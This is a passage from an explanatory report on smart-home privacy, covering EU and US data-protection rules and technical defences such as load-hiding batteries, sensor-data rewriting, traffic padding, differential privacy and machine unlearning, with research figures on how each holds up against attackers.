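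Another proposed article would state that companies may develop and run AI systems on the basis of their "legitimate interest", without asking for consent. Companies already do this, but its legality is disputed. They would still have to weigh their interest against the interests of the people concerned, who could object. Rudl (2026) argues in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the member states' position often makes data easier to use at the expense of privacy.

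The exception is narrower for health data. It would allow such data in a training set only if they were there incidentally, and a company that found them would have to delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. A company training a general energy forecast could use this exception, but one that builds a personal baseline to detect illness collects health data on purpose and would still need explicit consent or another exception.

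Two smaller changes also matter for homes. Companies would have to report a data breach to the regulator only if it is likely to cause a high risk, and they would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. The company would have to decide whether a leaked table of when people are usually home is a high risk. Companies would still generally need consent to read information from a user's device, but the exceptions would be clearer for services the user has requested, security and anonymous audience measurement.

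Parliament may push the other way. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes a June draft that largely keeps people's existing rights under the GDPR and adds oversight to the Data Act. On netzpolitik.org's page *Digitaler Omnibus*, Muna Turki reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data rights. Uber drivers, for instance, have requested their own data to defend their rights at work.

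### The United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, and protection depends largely on who holds the data. The best-known health privacy law, HIPAA, covers health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and companies that handle data on their behalf. HIPAA would normally cover the readings from the example resident's bed pad if a hospital provided it as part of treatment, but normally not if the resident bought the same pad in a shop.

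The FTC fills part of the gap by acting against companies that break their promises. In 2021 the maker of the period-tracking app Flo settled allegations that it had told Facebook and Google, among others, about users' pregnancies and cycles after promising to keep this information private. A federal rule also requires many health apps outside HIPAA to notify users of a breach, and the FTC counts unauthorised sharing as one. It first enforced the rule in 2023, when GoodRx, a service for finding cheaper medicines, agreed to pay $1.5 million. These cases depend on a broken promise or a missing notice, so a company that describes its inferences openly in its privacy policy is less likely to face one.

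Washington State's My Health My Data Act expressly defines health data to include inferences that a company draws from non-health information, including through machine learning. Since 2024, most companies have needed consent to collect such data beyond what a requested service requires, and a separate signed authorisation to sell them. Consumers can demand deletion and can sue. The act would probably cover an alert about late waking if the company uses it to identify illness, but not the thermostat readings alone.

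The act protects consumers and excludes people acting in an employment context. If a family in Seattle has a camera that infers their nanny is ill, the parents and children can invoke the law, but the nanny probably can't.

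## Protective measures and what they cost

The law offers little help to a nanny in her employer's home or to someone whose partner reads the app's data. Technical measures can help them, but each has a drawback, usually lower accuracy, expense or inconvenience. A fair test of a measure has to assume that the attacker knows about it and has adapted to it, but many published tests do not.

### Coarser readings

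A device that records less often hides short events from everyone who receives its readings, including the company that runs it. *Appliance Detection Using Very Low-Frequency Smart Meter Time Series* (Petralia, Charpentier and colleagues, 2023) compared 11 classifiers on five sets of meter data. Depending on the data set, the classifier had to decide whether an appliance had run on a given day or whether the home had one. The table gives the macro F1 on half-hourly readings for InceptionTime, the neural network that did best overall. Random guessing scores at most 0.5.

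| Appliance | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Water heater | 0.75 |
| Electric car | 0.72 |
| Cooker | 0.71 |
| Dishwasher | 0.62 |
| Microwave | 0.56 |
| Kettle | 0.50 |

Moving from one-minute to half-hourly readings lowered the average score of all the classifiers by almost 0.1 and InceptionTime's by 0.15. For kettles, the best classifier's score fell by 0.2. *Review of Smart Meter Data Analytics* (2018) describes an earlier rule of thumb that detection gets much worse once the gap between readings exceeds half the appliance's running time. By that rule, the gap has to be more than one minute to make a two-minute kettle boil much harder to detect, and more than three hours for a six-hour car charge.

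Absences are much harder to hide. Half-hourly readings still show whether a home is occupied, and even one reading a day reveals a holiday. An empty home where only the fridge runs uses about 3 kilowatt-hours a day. If the example resident normally uses 8, a week at 3 is easy to spot.

Coarser data are also less useful to the supplier. Petralia and colleagues, two of whom work for EDF, advise suppliers to take readings at least every 15 minutes. *The Role of Data Analysis in the Development of Intelligent Energy Networks* (2017) cites a study that found data recorded less often than every half hour too unreliable for most analysis. Residents can lose useful functions too, since a bed pad that reported once an hour could not count bed exits.

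### A battery between the home and the meter

A home battery can disguise a household's electricity use without any change to the meter. The meter records what the home uses, plus what the battery takes in and minus what it discharges. The electricity supplier and anyone who buys or intercepts the readings see only the combined figure.

In *Learning Defensive Policies against Diverse Inference Attacks for Smart Meter Privacy*, Zhang and Mustafa (2026) of the University of Manchester trained software to disguise smart meter readings by controlling a simulated battery. The software can charge or discharge the battery in ten patterns recorded from appliances such as kettles, toasters and microwaves. Charging in a kettle's pattern makes it look as if someone switched on a kettle, and discharging in that pattern subtracts a kettle's use from the reading. The software learned when to use each pattern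 by trying to make it hard for a separate neural network to reconstruct the original readings from the disguised ones.

They tested the disguise on UK-DALE and REDD, two public sets of recordings from British and American homes, against six load disaggregation programs that had not been used in the training. On the main test day in UK-DALE, the programs' average F1 for four appliances fell 79%, from 0.77 to 0.16. In REDD, their average F1 for five appliances fell 80%, from 0.49 to 0.10. On other days and in other homes, the reduction ranged from 32% to 94%.

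The result depends on a large battery that loses no energy. The main test assumed a capacity of 8 kilowatt-hours, a maximum power of 4 kilowatts and a daily limit of 8 kilowatt-hours on charging and discharging combined. Smaller batteries and lower limits protected much less:

| Capacity | Daily limit | Reduction in F1 (UK-DALE) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 kWh | 8 kWh | 33% |
| 4 kWh | 8 kWh | 42% |
| 8 kWh | 2 kWh | 24% |
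| 8 kWh | 4 kWh | 59% |
| 8 kWh | 8 kWh | 79% |
| 12 kWh | 8 kWh | 83% |

A real battery that lost 10% of the energy passing through it would waste about 0.4 kilowatt-hours a day under the main settings. In the simulation, the battery saved more money than it cost in wear because it charged when electricity was cheap, so the saving depends on a tariff that varies during the day. An earlier study, *Load Hiding of Household's Power Demand* (2014), defeated the disaggregation program it tested with only a 100 ampere-hour battery, but found powerful appliances the hardest to hide.

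No battery of this size can hide a long absence. The simulated battery operates between 10% and 90% of its charge, which gives it 6.4 kilowatt-hours of usable capacity. A home with only the fridge running draws about 21 kilowatt-hours from the grid in a week. The battery could raise that to 27 at most, compared with 56 in a normal week.

All six attackers had learned from ordinary readings, and Zhang and Mustafa did not retrain them on disguised ones. They call attackers who adapt to the disguise an important subject for future work. The 80% therefore measures the battery's protection only against attackers who do not know about it, and its protection against those who do is unknown.

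Using a battery to disguise a home's electricity use can fail completely once an attacker learns how the disguise works. *Evaluating Privacy Measures for Load Hiding* (Arzamasov and Böhm, 2024) describes a hypothetical home with four devices that run one at a time and draw 0–1, 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4 kilowatts. If the battery makes the second device look like the fourth and the fourth like the second, an attacker who doesn't know this will confuse the two, but one who does can swap the labels back.

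This swap scored 0.07 on the coefficient of determination, a popular privacy measure, which is almost as good as the 0 scored by random readings. Yet the mutual information, which measures how much one series reveals about another, was 2 bits, exactly enough to identify one device out of four, so the swap had hidden nothing. Arzamasov and Böhm checked 25 measures that researchers use to judge load hiding against seven basic requirements, and only five of the measures met six or more. Some published claims about load hiding may therefore rest on scores that have little to do with privacy.

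### Rewriting sensor data

Software on a phone or home hub can alter readings before an app receives them, so that the app can still recognise walking but can't tell who is walking. Hippo, the system in *Protecting Activity Sensing Data Privacy Using Hierarchical Information Dissociation* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), adds noise to a stretch of movement data, then uses a neural network to remove it. The reconstruction keeps the broad shape of the movement but loses much of the personal detail.

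The researchers measured how well classifiers could then recognise four activities and infer the wearer's gender. If men and women were equally common, random guesses about gender would be right 50% of the time.

| Data the app receives | Activity recognised | Gender inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.7% | 92.3% |
| Rewritten by ObscureNet, an earlier method | 92.9% | 81.6% |
| Rewritten by Hippo | 94.8% | 52.8% |
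| Rewritten by Hippo, one step coarser | 84.6% | 52.7% |

ObscureNet reduced the gender classifier's accuracy to about 20%, but because the classifier has only two possible answers, an attacker who knows the method can reverse each one and be right about 80% of the time. The goal for a trait with two possible values is therefore 50% accuracy, which Hippo nearly reaches.

The coarser setting is supposed to let users hide particular activities, such as making a phone call while walking. It cut the recognition of calls from 92.8% to 78.4% and kept the error in step counts below 5%. But it cut the recognition of walking by about as much, from 98.3% to 83.5%, so it did not hide calls selectively. Hippo needed 0.61 seconds on a server's graphics card to rewrite a short window of data, so a cheap wristband would have to send its original readings to a more powerful device to be rewritten.

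Newer methods address some of these problems. *Privacy on the Fly* (2025) avoids the delay by using past readings to predict how to alter the next one. It measured protection by the equal error rate, the point at which an attacker's false alarms and misses are equally common. Random guessing gives a rate of 50%. The rate rose from about 8% to 42% on one data set and 46% on another. The method in *Dynamic User-controllable Privacy-preserving Few-shot Sensing Framework* (2025) lets users list the activities they want to hide and replaces only those, using as few as eight examples.

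*C-AAE* (2025) focuses on re-identification. It anonymises the signal, then compresses it by storing only the changes between successive readings. This lowered the re-identification F1 score by 10 to 15 points compared with the anonymiser alone, while activity recognition stayed within 5 points of its score on the original data.

All these experiments used body-worn motion sensors. Altering the signals from such sensors can conceal a person's gait, but a log of door use and bed exits reveals a routine through its timing, and a late-waking alert depends on that timing being accurate.

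### Hiding network traffic

The size and timing of encrypted messages can still reveal when somebody speaks to a smart speaker or switches off a light. The most thorough defence sends data at the same rate all day, whether or not anything is happening. *Keeping the Smart Home Private with Smart(er) IoT Traffic Shaping* (2018) reported that this took about 40 kilobytes a second of extra traffic to keep the devices usable, or 104 gigabytes a month.

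The same paper proposes a cheaper method called stochastic traffic padding. It makes every real event look alike and adds decoy events at random times. If *p* is the share of periods with a real event, and *q* is the probability of a decoy in any other period, the share of visible events that are real is

*c* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*)

With real events in 1% of periods, decoys in 1% of the others reduce *c* from 100% to about 50%, and decoys in 9% reduce it to about 10%. The researchers replayed 12 hours of ordinary traffic from three devices to see how much more data this would take:

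| Device | Traffic at *c* = 50% | Traffic at *c* = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep monitor | 1.07 times normal | 1.44 times normal |
| Amazon Echo speaker | 1.63 times normal | 4.72 times normal |
| Smart switch | 1.68 times normal | 6.17 times normal |

These devices send so little that the extra traffic comes to tens of megabytes a month.

Random decoys do not hide a habit for long. Suppose a resident switches off the bedroom light between 23:00 and 23:10 every night, events last 15 seconds and *q* is 9%. Over three months, an observer would see about 324 events in a typical ten-minute slot and 406 in the 23:00 slot. Chance variation is about 17 events, so the bedtime would stand out. The researchers suggest timing the decoys to imitate the household's real patterns, which requires another model of its habits.

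The protection that padding gives depends on where it is added. A router that adds decoys as traffic leaves the home protects against the internet provider, but not against a neighbour who picks up the Wi-Fi signals inside the home, as in the experiment by Roszeitis and colleagues. Baena and colleagues note that padding applied by the device itself works against both, but that needs the manufacturer's cooperation.

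Researchers have retrained attackers on defended traffic, which the battery study did not do. Worae, Mastorakis and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Traffic Camouflage*, built a controller that decides every ten seconds whether to pad, split or delay messages, based on the previous ten seconds. It added 4.9% to 7.5% to the traffic and at most 0.64 milliseconds of delay. The attacker had to tell six types of device apart, and the table gives its macro F1:

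| Data set | No defence | Defended, attacker not retrained | Defended, attacker retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IoT-2022 | 0.917 | 0.796 | 0.925 |
| IoT Sentinel | 0.895 | 0.687 | 0.791 |
| UNSW | 0.854 | 0.732 | 0.832 |

Retraining removed all of the protection on the first data set, about half on IoT Sentinel, and most on the third. The study did not measure whether an attacker could still infer what residents were doing.

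### Differential privacy and its conflict with personalisation

The measures so far are tested against particular attackers, so a better attacker can overturn the result. Differential privacy instead limits what any attacker can learn. Let *D* and *D′* be two data sets that are identical except for one household's entire record. A randomised calculation *M* satisfies the definition if, for every set of possible results *S*,

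Pr[*M*(*D*) in *S*] ≤ *e^ε* × Pr[*M*(*D′*) in *S*]

The privacy budget, *ε*, sets the strength of the privacy guarantee. One household's data can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely at *ε* = 0.1, and up to about 55 times as likely at *ε* = 4.

The usual method adds random noise in proportion to how far one household could move the result. Suppose a company averages the wake times of 10,000 residents and counts any time outside 05:00–09:00 as the nearest limit. One household can then move the average by at most 240/10,000 minutes. At *ε* = 1, the noise changes the published average by about 1.4 seconds, which is too little to matter. If the company applies the same privacy guarantee to the example resident's own baseline, replacing the whole record could move the average by the full 240 minutes. The noise would then be about four hours, making a late-waking alert useless.

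A cleverer way of adding noise cannot get round this. Suppose a model has to say in which of *k* time slots the resident usually gets up, and is right with probability *a* whichever slot is true. If the record came from somebody with a different habit, the definition would let the probability of each answer fall by a factor of *e^ε* at most. The model must therefore still give each of the *k* − 1 wrong answers with a probability of at least *a*/*e^ε*. The probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so

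*a* ≤ *e^ε* / (*e^ε* + *k* − 1)

| *ε* | Highest accuracy with 2 slots | Highest accuracy with 10 slots |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 11% |
| 1 | 73% | 23% |
| 2 | 88% | 45% |
| 4 | 98% | 86% |

A model whose output barely depends on one household's data cannot fit that household closely. A privacy budget of 4 allows a useful personal model, but anyone else who can query it may learn the household's habits just as accurately.

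A company can make a weaker promise that protects one day at a time. Changing a single day out of 20 moves the resident's average wake time by at most 12 minutes, so the typical error at *ε* = 1 is 12 minutes. This hides whether the resident slept in on a particular Tuesday but still reveals the habit. Each release also adds to the privacy budget used, so recalculating the baseline every night for a month could use 30 times the budget of a single release.

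When Wang and colleagues compared Hippo with noise meant to provide differential privacy, the noise considerably reduced activity recognition, from 96.7% to 83.7%, but cut gender inference only from 92.3% to 79.4%, averaged over four budgets from 0.1 to 0.9. If such a budget had covered a whole window of movement data, the formula above would have limited gender inference to 71% even at 0.9. The noise therefore probably protected something smaller, such as single readings, and an attacker can combine many of those. *C-AAE* also warns that strong privacy budgets often severely weaken activity recognition.

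*Preventing Non-intrusive Load Monitoring Privacy Invasion* (2024) points out that noise scaled to a fixed maximum may work poorly for electricity readings because consumption varies so much over time. To hide the example household's kettle in a single reading at *ε* = 1, the noise would have to average 2,870 watts, which would also obscure a fridge that draws 90 watts. If the supplier needs only the total for 1,000 homes, the same noise comes to less than 3 watts per home.

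A personalised service can apply differential privacy to the part of the model that all households share. Each home then fits its own layer or baseline to its own readings and keeps the result, which needs no added noise while it stays in the home. However, the privacy guarantee would not cover this personal part, and it would fail if the home later sent its layer back for averaging without adding noise.

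### Guarding the personal part

Noise would ruin the personal part of the model, so that part needs access control, meaning limits on who can read it, who can query it and how detailed the answers are. A household can keep it on a hub at home, as HomeLLaMA does with its profiles, and encrypt it with a key that the company does not hold. The software can also return only a yes or no, or sharpen its confidence scores as Pelican does. A relative might then receive a late-waking alert without being able to open the table of wake times. These measures don't restrict a partner who is the administrator, so a separate account for each adult matters as much as encryption.

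Homomorphic encryption helps when a device is too weak to run the model. It lets a company calculate with encrypted readings and return an encrypted answer that only the holder of the key can read. Attaullah, Sanaullah and Jungeblut (2024), in *Analyzing Machine Learning Models for Activity Recognition*, tested three classifiers on smart-home data this way. A decision tree remained accurate and scored higher than on unencrypted data, more likely because of rounding or chance than because encryption improves a model. Encrypted computation is usually slower, and one earlier system in their review took 15.3 seconds to classify one example.

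### Deleting data and unlearning

After a company deletes a household's log, the log still affects the weights or averages of models trained on it. Deletion therefore has to cover the models too, as the settlement over Ring's videos required. Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. Liu et al. (2024), in *A Survey on Machine Unlearning*, define success as a model indistinguishable from one retrained without the deleted data.

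Removing one day's data from a simple average is easy. The example resident's mean wake time of 06:52 comes from 20 weekdays. If the resident asks the company to delete a day with a wake time of 07:30, the software subtracts that time from the total, divides by 19 and gets 06:50, exactly what the baseline would have been without that day.

Removing a day from the baseline can also reveal what the resident wanted to hide. If the average is 06:52 over 20 days and 06:50 after one day is removed, somebody who sees both averages and knows the number of days can calculate 20 × 06:52 − 19 × 06:50, counting in minutes after midnight, and get the removed day's time, 07:30. A company that removes one day at a time and lets others see the model before and after may expose that day more clearly than if it had left the baseline alone.

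A neural network has no formula for removing one household's data, because each training step depends on all the steps before it. *Machine Unlearning* (2024) divides the alternatives into exact and approximate unlearning. Exact unlearning still requires retraining but makes it faster. For example, a company could train ten models on ten separate groups of homes and combine their answers, then retrain only one when a household leaves. If training on all the homes takes 4.55 hours, as it did for the campus model of Atrey and colleagues, retraining one of the ten might take about 27 minutes, but each would learn from fewer people. Approximate unlearning adjusts the weights directly, which takes less computation but is harder to verify.

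If a membership inference test still detects a household's data after approximate unlearning, the model retains traces of that household, but a negative result shows only that this attack found none. The test should use a reference model, as the attack on the London meter models did.

There is little research on unlearning for sensor models. *Federated Unlearning for Human Activity Recognition* (2024) applies it to a shared activity model, which is difficult because all the participants' updates are already mixed together. There appears to be no published test of unlearning on a model fitted to one household. Such a model rarely needs it, since the company can delete the whole personal part. The company must also delete backups and any copy it used to improve the shared model. If it trained the shared part with differential privacy and a small privacy budget, that part is already close to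 what it would have been without the household's data.

### Matching measures to routes

Outputs are the hardest route to protect, because an alert has to tell somebody something in order to be useful. The measures cover the three routes of exposure as follows:

| Measure | Sensor stream | Outputs | Model and updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarser readings | Hides short events from every recipient, but not absences | Removes fine detail | Leaves less for the model to learn |
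| Battery | Disguises appliances in meter readings, untested against adapted attackers | Makes results based on the meter less reliable | The model learns disguised readings |
| Rewriting data | Hides traits or chosen activities from apps | Hides them only if the model sees rewritten data | Same condition |
| Traffic shaping | Hides timing from network observers, but not from the company | Hides when a message was sent | Hides when an update was sent, but not its content |
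| Differential privacy | Costly for one home, cheap for totals over many | Protects statistics about many homes | Protects the shared part |
| Access control | Limits who can read the log | Limits who gets alerts and in what detail | Protects the personal part, except from administrators |
| Deletion and unlearning | Removes stored readings | Cannot recall alerts already sent | Works only if it reaches models, backups and copies |
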